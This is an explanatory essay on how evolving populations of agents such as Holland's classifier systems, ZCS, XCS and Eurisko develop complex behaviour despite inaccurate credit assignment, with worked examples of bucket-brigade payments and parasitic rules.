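# How evolving populations of agents produce complex behaviour without accurate credit assignment

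## Credit assignment and the claim that complexity can do without it

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much of a result each contributor is responsible for, and rewarding each one accordingly. It arises in machine learning whenever many decisions, or many programs, contribute to a single score. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the problem in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects six later definitions and finds that all of them address the problem he described.

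Some researchers have tried to produce capable software by evolving it instead of designing it. A computer holds a population of small programs. The ones that score well multiply, the ones that score badly disappear, and random changes supply new ones. Because the programs interact, each one's score depends partly on what the others do. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) claims that elaborate behaviour evolves in such populations even though rewards can go to programs that did nothing to earn them, or that did harm.

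The units in these populations include if-then rules, rules of thumb, programs that copy themselves and, most recently, language models with a set of instructions. Each counts as an agent as long as selection can keep or discard it separately from the others.

### Which step, which agent, which part

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the example of a chess program that learns from its own games. The program gets +1 for a win, -1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, and no reward before the game ends. The last move rarely deserves all the credit, so the program has to find out which earlier moves mattered. This problem is called temporal credit assignment, and it applies to observations as well as actions. In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber imagine someone following directions to a station, turning left at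 the first traffic light and right at the second. A learner told only whether it reached the station must discover that it needs to remember whether it has already passed a light.

Current systems face the same difficulty at a much larger scale. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a setup in which language models fixing software took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. Several common training methods score an attempt once, at the end, and give every token the same credit. Zhang calls this crude but workable on short runs. In a long run that fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

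In a group, credit assignment also involves working out which members produced the reward. If two agents were both active at the decisive step, identifying that step doesn't show which of them was responsible. When a different agent acts at each step, identifying the step also identifies the agent, so one payment scheme can try to do both. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tries this using auctions among language-model agents.

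Credit assignment also happens inside a single agent. *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?* explains that when a neural network makes an error, the training algorithm divides the blame among the network's parameters and adjusts each one to reduce the error. Backpropagation, the standard method, uses calculus to work out how much a small change in each parameter would change the error. This works because the whole network is one formula with known derivatives. Baum and Durdanovic's claim concerns credit between agents, and a population of separately selected programs has no such formula.

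Records of past behaviour may not help either. Zhang gives a small proof, roughly as follows. A hidden coin decides which of two actions an agent takes, and the log records success every time. In one world, action 1 always works, while action 0 works only when the coin selects it. In another world, the roles are reversed. Averaged over the coin, action 1 is better by half a point of reward in the first world and worse by half a point in the second, yet both worlds produce the same log. A reader therefore cannot tell from the log whether choosing action 1 helped or hurt. To find out, an experimenter would have to restore the earlier situation and try the other action.

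### What selection needs

Selection does not require credit assignment. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) describes evolution as the variation and selection of replicators, where a replicator is anything that makes or receives copies of itself. It requires only that agents differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that the differences affect how many copies each agent leaves. A programmer can implement this by adding up each agent's score, copying the high scorers with small changes and deleting the low scorers. The procedure uses only each agent's total score, without tracing how the agent earned it.

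For two of the three kinds of credit, this mostly saves work. Selection keeps or removes an agent with nine useful instructions and one harmful one as a whole, without identifying which instruction did what. Over many generations, variants without the harmful instruction outscore variants that have it and replace them, though this takes many trials. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, counts evolution as a credit assignment algorithm, but a "relatively dumb" one. That description is fair if the credit is for leaving copies. Whether agents that leave more copies also benefit others depends on the rules under which they interact.

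Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which Miller and Drexler treat as the simplest useful case, make this concrete. The programs in them played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. A lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0. If both defect, each gets 1. Miller and Drexler ran a simulation with three strategies: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and afterwards repeats the opponent's last move. Each pair played 200 moves, and a strategy's total score set its numbers in the next generation. The payoffs imply these scores per game:

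| Strategy | Against always-cooperate | Against Tit for Tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 600 | 600 | 199 |
| Always defect | 1,000 | 204 | 200 |

Defectors did very well at first by exploiting cooperators. This left fewer cooperators to exploit, so the defectors' scores fell, and Tit for Tat then drove them to extinction.

An evolutionarily stable strategy, a term from the biologist John Maynard Smith, is one that a rare alternative cannot displace once it has become common. Miller and Drexler apply the term more loosely, to whole classes of similar strategies. A rare defector among Tit for Tat players scores 204 a game while its neighbours score 600, so it cannot spread. A lone Tit for Tat player among defectors cannot spread either, because it scores 199 against their 200. Universal defection is therefore stable against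 a single newcomer, even though everyone scores a third of what they could. Miller and Drexler regard this stability as trivial, since a small group of Tit for Tat players can take over by cooperating with one another. On the scores above, with random pairing, they need to make up only about one player in 400. Still, a strategy that is stable under a given set of rules can be bad for the population.

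Forests are an example from the same paper. Plants compete for light by growing taller than their neighbours, which requires huge columns of wood. If they could cooperate, they would cover the ground with something like moss and store the energy as sugar or starch instead. Tree trunks are intricate, and selection produced them largely because trees compete with other trees.

### The claim and its origin

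Baum and Durdanovic state their claim in section 2 of their paper: "Such systems evolve complex behavior but not accurate credit assignment." The sentence ends a paragraph that names real ecologies and four kinds of software. Tierra and Avida are populations of self-copying computer programs. Eurisko is Douglas Lenat's collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that modify and evaluate one another. John Holland's classifier systems are populations of if-then rules that bid for the chance to act.

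In all of these, Baum and Durdanovic argue, some agents can get richer while making the system worse, because things of value have no owner, or because agents can create wealth from nothing or take it without consent. An arrangement that is best for each agent given the others may then not be best for the whole, and evolution cannot improve the system by improving its agents one at a time. Their remedy is to enforce property rights and to conserve money, two ideas that *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) credits to Baum and to Jürgen Schmidhuber respectively. Their example is classifier systems, where many rules are active when a reward arrives, no rule clearly owns it, and the active rules usually share it. Kwee and colleagues agree about this weakness, and say that the Hayek machine, Baum's alternative, exists partly to close loopholes that let an agent in Holland's scheme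 profit from actions that did the system no good.

Baum and Durdanovic cite two earlier works for the general claim, and the support is uneven. Miller and Drexler write that biological ecosystems have produced creatures of great beauty and complexity, but that anyone who wants a population that organises itself to solve problems should look to markets. They also describe agents in Eurisko that took credit for others' work. But they wrote in 1988, before Tierra and Avida existed, and present many of their points as hypotheses for testing. The other work is a 1998 essay by Baum. Part of its abstract, which a reading group reprinted in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), describes a survey of catastrophic failures in biological evolution, real economies and AI programs that lacked the right economic structure. Such failures are relevant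 to bad credit assignment but are less obviously evidence that complex behaviour can arise despite it.

"Such systems" is also vague. It could mean the whole list or only classifier systems, the subject of the previous two sentences. The citation of Miller and Drexler supports the broad reading, since their examples are ecologies and Eurisko. On that reading, the claim covers four very different programs and might hold for some but not others.

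### What "complex" and "accurate" have to mean

"Complex behaviour" can be read here as behaviour that depends on many interacting parts or agents, whether or not it serves any outside purpose. It can't mean solving hard problems that an experimenter sets, because the claim would then contradict the introduction of the same paper, where Baum and Durdanovic write that classifier systems never managed to chain modules together to solve interesting problems. An experimenter can test for complexity in the weaker sense by removing parts and checking whether the behaviour changes. This is a fairly weak requirement, which tangled and useless code might meet. Evidence that selection built the behaviour up over many generations and then kept it is more useful than a count of its parts.

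"Accurate" needs a comparison with and without the agent. Let $V(S)$ be the average payment that a population $S$ receives from outside for solving a task. Credit assignment is accurate if an agent $i$ comes out ahead only when

$$V(S) > V(S \text{ without } i).$$

This condition is close to what Baum and Durdanovic say of their own system, in which a new agent can profit only by raising the total that the world pays, provided the agents make only profitable trades. It restricts the direction of an agent's effect but not the amount, so an agent may add 50 and receive 5, or add 5 and receive 50. Difference rewards follow a stricter rule, which pays each agent exactly the difference it makes. A system's credit assignment is inaccurate if even one kind of agent reliably profits while lowering $V$.

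Under these definitions, a system confirms the claim if harmful agents prosper in it and complex behaviour also evolves. The bad credit assignment need not cause the complexity, and Baum and Durdanovic do not say that it does.

### A shared reward

If a task pays 100 and agent A, working alone, succeeds 90% of the time, A earns 90 on average. If agent B also becomes active on the task and gets in the way, reducing the success rate to 60%, the average payment falls to 60, and the system splits it equally between the two agents.

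| | A alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 60% |
| Average payment to the system | 90 | 60 |
| A's income | 90 | 30 |
| B's income | 0 | 30 |

B has gained 30 by joining, and the system has lost 30. Selection keeps B because its income is positive, and doesn't favour A over B because the two now earn the same. If B needed fewer resources to run, it would spread faster than A, even though A does the work.

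More testing would not help, because B's 30 is already an average and further trials would only confirm it. By contrast, when a training method gives every token in a successful answer the same credit, some useless tokens benefit by luck, and that luck tends to even out over many answers.

A third agent, C, can add to the damage B does. Suppose C lowers the success rate by another 30 points. The payment drops to 30 and each agent gets 10. C gains 10 by joining, the system loses another 30, and C remains as long as running it costs less than 10. This is a tragedy of the commons, a phrase Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. A shared resource is ruined because each user gains by taking more while the others bear most of the loss. The resource here is the reward, but in other systems it can be processor time or memory.

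Selection would eliminate B if it acted on whole teams, because A alone would score 90 and A with B would score 60. *The Credit Assignment Problem* reports that one branch of classifier research did this by evolving entire rule sets, each kept or discarded as a whole. The drawback is that a useful rule in a bad set is discarded with it.

So far the example shows bad credit assignment but no complexity, which could arise from A's response. Suppose a variant of A becomes active only in situations that B fails to recognise. Whenever it works alone it earns 90 instead of 30, so it spreads. A variant of B that also recognises those situations can then collect its 30 again, so it spreads too. After many rounds both lines have elaborate conditions for when to act, yet the task still succeeds no more than 90% of the time. Miller and Drexler note that when agents evolve in response to one another,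 evolution also produces the pressures on them, which "arguably" makes the whole system richer. The hedge seems right, because such a race might equally well stall after two rounds, or end when B's descendants crowd out the agents they depend on.

### What to ask of each system

Whether a real system behaves like the example depends on how its builders set it up. Four questions bring out the differences.

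- What does selection keep or discard? It may be a single rule, a program with its whole lineage, or a team, and B survives only where B has a score of its own.
- Who pays? An experimenter may reward solved tasks, agents may pay one another, or an agent may be able to raise its own score with no payer at all.
- Who can claim the reward? An equal split among everyone present let B in. A rule that gave the reward to one identifiable owner would have changed B's income and perhaps its fate.
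- Is there an outside task? Without one, $V(S)$ has no value, and nobody can say that an agent lowered it.

The last question matters most for Tierra, where the programs do nothing but copy themselves. A program there can certainly exploit another's work. But if nobody outside the population wants anything from it, it isn't clear what would count as accurate credit assignment.

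## Holland's classifier systems: rules that pay one another

John Holland, the University of Michigan computer scientist who invented the genetic algorithm, introduced classifier systems in 1976 and built the first one with Judith Reitman two years later. A classifier system is a set of if-then rules that learns how to act in an environment from occasional rewards. Each rule has a strength, a number that estimates how useful the rule is. Selection keeps or discards individual rules according to their strengths.

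Many of the rules that matter act long before any reward arrives, so Holland made the rules pay one another. To act, a rule pays the rules that acted just before it and made its action possible. He compared each rule to a middleman, who stays in business only if he takes in at least as much as he pays out.

### One cycle

The rules read and write messages, which are strings of 0s and 1s on a shared list. A rule's condition is a string of 0, 1 and #, where # accepts either digit, so the condition 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, describes a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

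1. The environment puts a message on the list that describes its current state.
2. The system finds every rule whose condition matches a message on the list.
3. The matching rules bid against one another for the right to act.
4. The winners post messages of their own, and one winner sets the action that the system takes.
5. Each winner pays its bid to the rules whose messages it matched, and any reward from the environment comes in.

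Holland, in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, gives the bid of a rule $C$ at time $t$ as

$$b(C,t) = c \, r(C) \, s(C,t)$$

where $s$ is the rule's strength, $r$ is its specificity and $c$ is a constant well below 1, such as 1/8. Specificity measures how much information the condition demands. If it is the share of positions that are not #, then a rule with condition 1#1 and strength 240 bids 20, while a rule with condition 111 and strength 200 bids 25. The weaker rule wins because it is more specific. Holland's reason for this is that a rule demanding more information is more likely to be relevant to the situation at hand.

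A winning rule's strength then changes like this:

$$s(C,t+1) = s(C,t) - b(C,t) + \text{bids received} + \text{reward received}$$

A rule receives bids from the rules that respond to its message on the next step. If a winning rule matched messages from several rules, those rules split its bid equally. Holland named the scheme the bucket brigade, after a line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. It needs no record of what happened many steps ago, because every payment is between rules that acted one step apart.

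From time to time, a genetic algorithm breeds new rules. It picks two parents with probability proportional to strength, swaps parts of their strings and occasionally changes a character. The offspring replace existing rules, usually weak ones. Strength therefore affects both which rules act now and which exist later. The algorithm doesn't have to wait for the strengths to settle before it breeds new rules.

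### A chain of five rules

Suppose five rules have to fire in order to finish a task, which pays 100 to the last one. They all start at strength zero and each bids a tenth of its strength. No other rules compete, so the chain runs even when the bids are zero. On every pass, the strengths change as follows:

$$S_i \leftarrow 0.9\,S_i + 0.1\,S_{i+1} \quad (i = 1,\dots,4), \qquad S_5 \leftarrow 0.9\,S_5 + 100$$

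Rule 5 settles at a strength of 1,000, where the tenth it pays equals the 100 it receives. Rule 4 then receives 100 from rule 5, so it also settles at 1,000, and the same goes for the other three. Grefenstette (1988) proves the general result in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* that all the rules in a chain like this have equal strength at equilibrium.

Getting there takes a while:

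| Passes | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 190 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 271 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 8.6 | 81 | 410 |
| 20 | 43 | 133 | 323 | 608 | 878 |
| 50 | 569 | 750 | 888 | 966 | 995 |

Holland acknowledges that credit needs on the order of $n$ passes to reach a rule $n$ steps back. The first payment does arrive after about that many passes, but it is tiny. Rule 5 first exceeds half its final strength on pass 7, and rule 1 does so on pass 47.

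If the genetic algorithm runs after pass 5, it will probably destroy the chain. Bull describes a common replacement method in which a rule's chance of removal is proportional to 1 divided by its strength. If one of these five rules must be removed, it will be rule 1 about 98% of the time. But the task can't be finished without rule 1, and given enough passes its strength would have equalled that of the other rules. Rule 5, by contrast, has an 82% chance of being picked as a parent.

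Starting the rules at zero exaggerates the bias against early rules, but the bias remains if they start higher. If all five rules started at 100, rule 5 would be at 469 after five passes, while rule 1 would still be at about 100 because rule 2 would pay it about what it paid out. Rule 1's share of the risk would then be 27%, against 6% for rule 5.

In practice, early rules may never catch up. Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg made this point in a 1989 review, quoted in Cliff and Ross (1995), *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*. They suggested two causes. Each step involves some chance, so a run that starts from an early rule is less likely to reach the reward than one that starts from a late rule. Late rules also tend to have more sequences leading into them, so they get reinforced more often. In the worked chain, the first cause means that if each rule is followed by the next only nine times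 in ten, the strengths settle at 1,000, 900, 810, 729 and 656, counting back from the reward, and more passes won't close the gap.

To speed up credit assignment, Holland proposed a "bridging" rule that stays active for a whole plan. In his example, the detailed rules for going home depend on where the car is parked and what errands there are, but a general "going home" rule stays active throughout and collects a reward on arrival. The next time the plan begins, the general rule passes more credit to the rule that activated it, so credit moves from the end of the plan to the beginning in one step.

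He expected the genetic algorithm to find such rules and build detailed plans around them. Grefenstette cites experiments by Rick Riolo in which classifier systems struggled with chains of about eight steps unless they had bridging rules that were specially designed rather than evolved. In *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment* (1989), Liepins, Hilliard and colleagues also questioned whether the bucket brigade was adequate. They got better results on simple mazes by adding two other techniques to it, though their experiments were limited.

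### Rules that earn by being present

The bridging rule works because Holland divides each reward from the environment equally among all the rules active at that moment. The "going home" rule earns its share by being active at the right time, but so does any useless or harmful rule active at the same time, which is how agent B prospered in the shared-reward example. Baum and Durdanovic object to this feature, but removing it would also take away the reward that makes bridging work.

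Not every classifier system has the loophole. In Bull's account of Holland's system, the whole reward goes to the rule that produced the last action, so a rule gets nothing from the environment merely for being active. Baum and Durdanovic's objection is therefore strong against the version in Holland's paper but weaker against this one.

Holland considers cheating between rules. He imagines a parasite that posts the message a later rule $C$ responds to, without doing the work $C$ needs. $C$ also requires the environment to be in a certain state, and since the parasite hasn't brought that state about, $C$ often fails to fire. The parasite pays its own bid each time and often gets nothing back, so it eventually goes broke. This argument is sound when the parasite acts alone. Holland mentions the case where the parasite and the honest rule are active at the same time, but doesn't analyse it.

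His formula shows what happens in that case. Suppose $C$ bids 100 and a useful rule $H$ receives all of it, which keeps $H$ at a strength of 1,000 with a bid rate of 0.1. Now the parasite starts firing alongside $H$. $C$ still fires because $H$ does its work, but $C$ splits its 100 between the two rules that sent it messages. Both settle at a strength of 500. The parasite earns as much as it bids, and $H$ can bid only 50, half as much as before. Any rival that bids more than 50 can now take $H$'s place, even if it does nothing useful. The income of the rules that send messages to $H$ will halve too.

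### Why a stable chain needs rising bids

A rule that acts pays its own bid and receives the next rule's bid. Without outside reward, it goes broke unless the next bid is, on average, at least as high as its own. If the bids are equal, it only breaks even, so any tax or occasional failure makes it lose money. Baum and Durdanovic therefore say that a configuration is stable only if rules are, on average, followed by rules with higher bids. They credit the point to Baum in 1996 and, independently, to the economists Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig in 1999.

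The system also uses bids to set priorities, which causes a problem. Suppose a programmer writes rules for a robot and wants "stop if there is an obstacle" to override "go forward". The programmer would naturally let the first rule bid 80 and the second 50. The stop rule then pays 80 to act, but the ordinary steering rule that takes over after the robot stops pays it only 50, so it loses 30. It loses strength every time it works properly, and since it bids a fixed fraction of its strength, its bid drifts down towards 50, where it no longer reliably overrides "go forward".

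A programmer can thus write a set of rules that works but becomes unstable once the rules pay one another. Stephanie Forrest proved in 1985 that the language of classifier systems is universal, meaning that it can express any computation. Baum and Durdanovic point out that it may not be universal if only sets of rules that stay stable under the payments are counted.

The same issue affects default hierarchies, one of the more attractive structures in Holland's theory. A default rule is general and often wrong, but right often enough to make a profit. An exception rule covers some of the cases that the default gets wrong. Because the exception is more specific, it should outbid the default in those cases, which spares the default from paying for a mistake. The two rules help each other, and exceptions can have exceptions. Such interdependence could make behaviour complex without anyone designing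 it.

But a rule's strength settles where its bid equals its income, whatever its specificity. Suppose the exception outbids the default whenever the default would be wrong, and both rules earn 100 each time they act. Both bids then drift towards 100, so the exception loses its advantage and the default can start winning cases that it gets wrong. Those mistakes reduce the default's strength and therefore its bid, so the hierarchy doesn't necessarily collapse, but it makes more mistakes than Holland's description suggests.

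### A rule that profits by leading to failure

Grefenstette built a small example in which the bucket brigade gives credit to a harmful rule. Each episode starts at random in one of two states. From the first, the system can earn a reward of 1,000. From the second, it reaches a point where rule R5, which leads to a reward of 300, competes with rule R4, which leads to zero.

R4 should lose, but a third rule, R6, prevents this. R6 fires in two states. It earns 1,000 in one and nothing in the other, which is the state R4 leads to. Because R6 has only one strength, it bids the same amount in both states, so part of what it earns in the good state funds its payments to R4 for leading to the bad one.

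Grefenstette compared this with an older method, the profit-sharing plan. That method waits until the episode ends, and then moves the strength of each rule that fired a little way towards the reward:

$$S_i \leftarrow (1-b)\,S_i + b\,p$$

where $b$ is the bid rate and $p$ is the reward. A rule at strength 100 in an episode that pays 500 goes to 140 when $b$ is 0.1. Over time, each rule's strength approaches the average reward of the episodes in which it took part. After 1,000 episodes without any breeding, the strengths were:

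| Method | R4 (leads to 0) | R5 (leads to 300) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | 644 | 300 | 526 |
| Profit sharing | 4 | 300 | 628 |

Without R4, the system would reach the best possible average of 650. R4 comes out ahead while lowering what the whole system earns, so the credit assignment is inaccurate in the strict sense. The bucket brigade credits a rule for handing over to a high-strength successor, whether or not that successor can use what it gets. This error also doesn't depend on sharing a reward among idle rules, since only one rule fires at a time here.

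Profit sharing does better even though it rewards every rule that took part. In Grefenstette's setting, a rule can take part only by choosing an action, so bystanders get no reward, and one rule's reward doesn't reduce another's. Grefenstette warns that the method may not carry over to systems where many rules fire at once, which is the kind Holland had in mind.

He then ran a larger test that included breeding. It used 288 states in 9 rows, and each run through them took eight decisions. Rewards ranged from 0 to 1,000, and the early decisions mattered a great deal. Besides the two classifier systems, he tried systems in the style of LS-1, a program by Stephen Smith that evolves whole lists of rules and scores each list as a unit. One of them was his own system, RUDI. The scores are averages over five runs:

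| System | What it gives credit to | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| RUDI | Whole lists, plus individual rules in two ways | 943 |
| LS-1.5 | Whole lists, plus individual rules by profit sharing | 791 |
| LS-1.0 | Whole lists only | 724 |
| Classifier system | Individual rules, by profit sharing | 632 |
| Classifier system | Individual rules, by bucket brigade | 468 |
| Random choices | Nothing | 250 |

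LS-1.0 doesn't track how good each of its rules is. When several rules match, it picks one at random. It still beat both systems that tracked the worth of every rule, because a harmful rule gets no advantage from lowering its own list's score. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the classifier systems held at most 128 rules, while the others kept fifty lists of 64. Grefenstette also says the classifier results depend on settings that nobody yet knew how to tune.

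RUDI uses profit sharing to choose which rule should act, because it predicts reward better than the bucket brigade does. It uses bucket-brigade strength only to sort the rules in each list. Rules that fire in the same chain tend to have similar bucket-brigade strengths, so sorting puts them next to each other, and offspring tend to inherit them together. The bucket brigade was therefore a decent guide to which rules work together, even though it predicted their value poorly.

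### Over-general rules on a longer path

R6 caused trouble because it treated two different states as one. Cliff and Ross found that similar rules wrecked ZCS, a much simpler classifier system that Wilson published in 1994. ZCS has no message list and no bidding between individual rules. When an input arrives, matching rules that recommend the same action form a group, and the system picks a group at random, with probability proportional to its total strength. The group that acts passes part of its strength back to the group that acted before it. If no suitable rule matches, the system creates one that fits the input and has a random action, a step called covering.

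Cliff and Ross first repeated Wilson's experiments, in which a simulated animal looks for food on a grid with trees in the way, and got the same near-optimal results. Then they made a test they expected to be easy, with a single winding path through the trees and food at one end. Every cell on the path looks different from every other, and only one of eight possible moves leads towards the food. They varied the length of the path and did ten runs of 10,000 trials at each length.

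ZCS did fine on a path of 6 cells. At 9 cells, its performance sometimes dropped briefly. At 10, one of these drops returned the average almost to its level before any learning. Beyond 11, the worst stretches were worse than moving at random, and at 14 the average was rarely near the best possible. Individual runs found good sets of rules and then lost them. In one run with 13 cells, after more than 8,500 trials of learning, the animal did worse than random for about 500 trials in a row.

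Cliff and Ross traced the collapses to two causes that reinforce each other. Rules near the food breed too much. The animal starts at a random cell but always ends at the food, so on a 14-cell path it visits the nearest cell 14 times as often as the farthest. ZCS also discounts payments at every step, keeping 71% each time, so the farthest rules receive about an eighty-fifth of what the nearest rules receive. Rules for the far cells are few and weak, so the system deletes them to make room for more rules about the last few steps. If the last rule for a cell disappears, covering generates a random replacement, which is wrong seven times out of eight.

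The other cause is over-general rules. The second and seventh cells on the path look alike in most respects, but the animal has to go south from the second and north from the seventh. A rule with # in four places matches both and recommends going south. It gains so much strength near the food that it also beats the other rules in the seventh cell, where it is wrong. It takes many failures to reduce that strength.

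To show that such rules came from near the food, Cliff and Ross trained ZCS on only the last four cells and then checked which moves it would make on an 18-cell path. Its rules already strongly favoured wrong moves in eight of the fourteen cells it had never visited. In one other cell, an over-general rule favoured the right move by chance.

Bull reports that, despite these failures, ZCS performed optimally on several well-known test problems in later work from 2002, though it was particularly sensitive to some of its settings. He doesn't say that it handled long chains. ZCS's method of picking winners at random also seriously harmed Baum and Durdanovic's system when they added it.

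### What classifier systems learned to do

Goldberg produced the best-known early success in 1983, with a simulated gas pipeline. His system had to use hourly readings of flow and pressure to set the inflow and detect leaks. With 60 rules and room for five messages, it became an effective controller after about 1,000 simulated days. Holland cites the same work as a concrete example of a default hierarchy, a structure that theory had predicted.

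Other researchers used Holland's system to recognise letters, predict sequences, manage a spacecraft's power and model markets. A later classifier system, built to test designs for fighter aircraft in simulation, generated manoeuvres that pilots already knew and some new ones. In each case, rules that evolved separately produced useful behaviour together.

It is less clear how far this supports the claim that complexity evolves without accurate credit. A hierarchy of defaults and exceptions depends on many interacting parts, so it meets the weak standard for complex behaviour. But 60 rules is not many, and a fighter simulation or a pipeline gives more frequent feedback than a long path with a reward only at the end. Where the reward was far away, inaccurate credit mostly destroyed what had evolved. Systems that selected whole teams did best on Grefenstette's eight-step problem.

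Baum and Durdanovic believed that classifier systems had never chained rules together to solve an interesting problem. If they meant their sentence about complex behaviour mainly for classifier systems, they gave the method more credit than that view supports.

### XCS: breeding rules that predict well

Cliff and Ross thought the remedy was to judge rules by how accurately they predict, and Wilson was already building a system that did so, which he published in 1995 as XCS. Each rule in XCS predicts the payoff from taking its recommended action in the situations it covers. The genetic algorithm favours rules that predict accurately, whether the predicted payoff is high or low.

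Each rule $j$ has a prediction $p_j$ and an average error $\varepsilon_j$. When the system has acted and the payoff $P$ is known, every rule that recommended the action updates both, with a learning rate $\beta$:

$$\varepsilon_j \leftarrow \varepsilon_j + \beta\,(|P - p_j| - \varepsilon_j), \qquad p_j \leftarrow p_j + \beta\,(P - p_j)$$

If the task isn't finished yet, $P$ includes the best payoff that the system predicts for the next step, multiplied by a discount factor. The error then gives an accuracy:

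$$\kappa_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_0, \qquad \kappa_j = \alpha\left(\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon_j}\right)^{\nu} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is an error small enough to ignore, and $\alpha$ and $\nu$ control how quickly accuracy falls beyond it. Finally, XCS divides each rule's accuracy by the total accuracy of all the rules that recommended the same action at that moment, and moves the rule's fitness towards this share. These formulas come from Bull's overview. *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, by Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown, traces three successive versions of the accuracy function, so other descriptions of XCS may differ.

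An example shows what changes. Take $\varepsilon_0 = 10$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\nu = 5$, and compare three rules:

| Rule | Payoffs that follow it | Average payoff | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, near the food | Always 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Over-general | 1,000 or 0, equally often | 500 | 500 | About 0.0000000003 |
| Right, far from the food | Always 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

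Selection by payoff favours the over-general rule over the correct rule that applies far from the food. Selecting by accuracy instead gives the correct rule an enormous advantage, which deals with the more damaging of the two problems that Cliff and Ross found.

XCS tackles the other problem by choosing parents from a single group, the rules that recommended the same action in the current situation. A rule for a distant cell therefore doesn't have to compete with rules for cells next to the food for the chance to breed. When a group breeds depends on how long ago it last bred. Deletion depends partly on how crowded each rule's groups are, which helps protect rules for rarely visited places.

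XCS avoids the bidding problem because it has no bids. It chooses an action from a fitness-weighted average of the predictions, and a rule loses nothing by acting. Each rule estimates the whole of $P$ and does not receive a share of it, so a bystander does not reduce any other rule's payoff.

XCS keeps some of the old competition between rules, because a rule's fitness is a share that depends on which other rules are present. Lanzi points out that when only one rule applies in a situation, it gets a high fitness there even if it is inaccurate. The over-general rule in the example above has an accuracy close to zero, but its share is 100% if no other rule applies. It can then breed and harm the system's performance.

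Long chains are also still a problem, because the difference in value between right and wrong moves shrinks with distance from the reward. Suppose that food is worth 1,000 and the discount factor is 0.71, as in Cliff and Ross's tests. One step from the food, the right move is worth 1,000, and bumping into a tree, which wastes a step, is worth 710. Any rule that confuses the two makes a big error. Fifteen steps away, the right move is worth 8.3 and the wasted one 5.9. A rule that recommends going south in two cells at about that distance, correctly in one and wrongly in the other, is off by only a point or two. With $\varepsilon_0$ at 10, XCS treats that rule as perfectly accurate, so over-general rules return at the far end of the path, where ZCS also had trouble.

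A smaller $\varepsilon_0$ or a weaker discount moves the problem further away. But in a noisy environment, a smaller $\varepsilon_0$ also makes XCS penalise rules more heavily for errors that come only from chance.

XCS also rewards rules that don't raise the system's income, so its credit assignment isn't accurate in that sense. A rule that reliably predicts a payoff of zero is as fit as one that reliably predicts 1,000, and Bull describes the aim as a complete and accurate map of what every action leads to. A rule that predicts zero can help the system avoid bad actions, but two rules that make the same accurate prediction both have some fitness even if one would do. Unlike in the bucket brigade, a rule like R4 can't win by attracting payments from a rich successor. XCS would try to learn what R4's action leads to, and avoid that action.

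Bull wrote his overview twenty-five years after Holland and Reitman's first system. By then XCS had largely replaced ZCS, and most of the applications in the book he was introducing used XCS. Few of these applications had much to do with long chains of rules. They included data mining, financial forecasting and industrial control, where people could read the rules afterwards and learn something about the problem. Payment between agents continued elsewhere, and the language-model agents that Qi and colleagues described in 2026 again compete in auctions.

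## Eurisko: heuristics that judged and rewarded one another

In a classifier system, one rule raises another rule's strength by transferring some of its own. The agents in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, were heuristics that created, changed and evaluated one another. A heuristic could instead raise another's score, or its own, without giving anything up.

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. AM started with basic ideas from set theory and 243 heuristics for exploring them. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. After about 200 discoveries, AM began to find fewer good concepts and defined such things as numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko,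 the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

Lenat thought the heuristics were at fault. He had written them for sets, and they gave poor guidance about numbers. AM's judging heuristics assessed each new concept but never evolved. In Eurisko, Lenat stored heuristics in the same form as every other concept, so that heuristics could work on heuristics.

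### Units, slots and Worth

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat calls each entry in the program a unit. A unit can represent a heuristic, a mathematical operation or a type of weapon, and it stores its information in named slots. A heuristic has slots for the conditions under which it applies, the actions it takes, and who or what created it.

Lenat spent years finding a form in which heuristics could usefully change one another. At first each heuristic had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, and many of these slots held over a page of code. Changes to such large pieces almost always ruined them. Lenat gradually divided the code among dozens of specialised slots, reducing the average piece from 60 lines to 3. A high percentage of the changes then produced heuristics that worked.

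The Worth slot holds a number between 0 and 1,000 that rates how useful the unit has been. Eurisko picks a topic, then a task within that topic, and then the heuristics that might help with the task. Other things being equal, it prefers heuristics with a higher Worth. A heuristic with a high Worth therefore gets more computing time, and so more chances to create and change other units.

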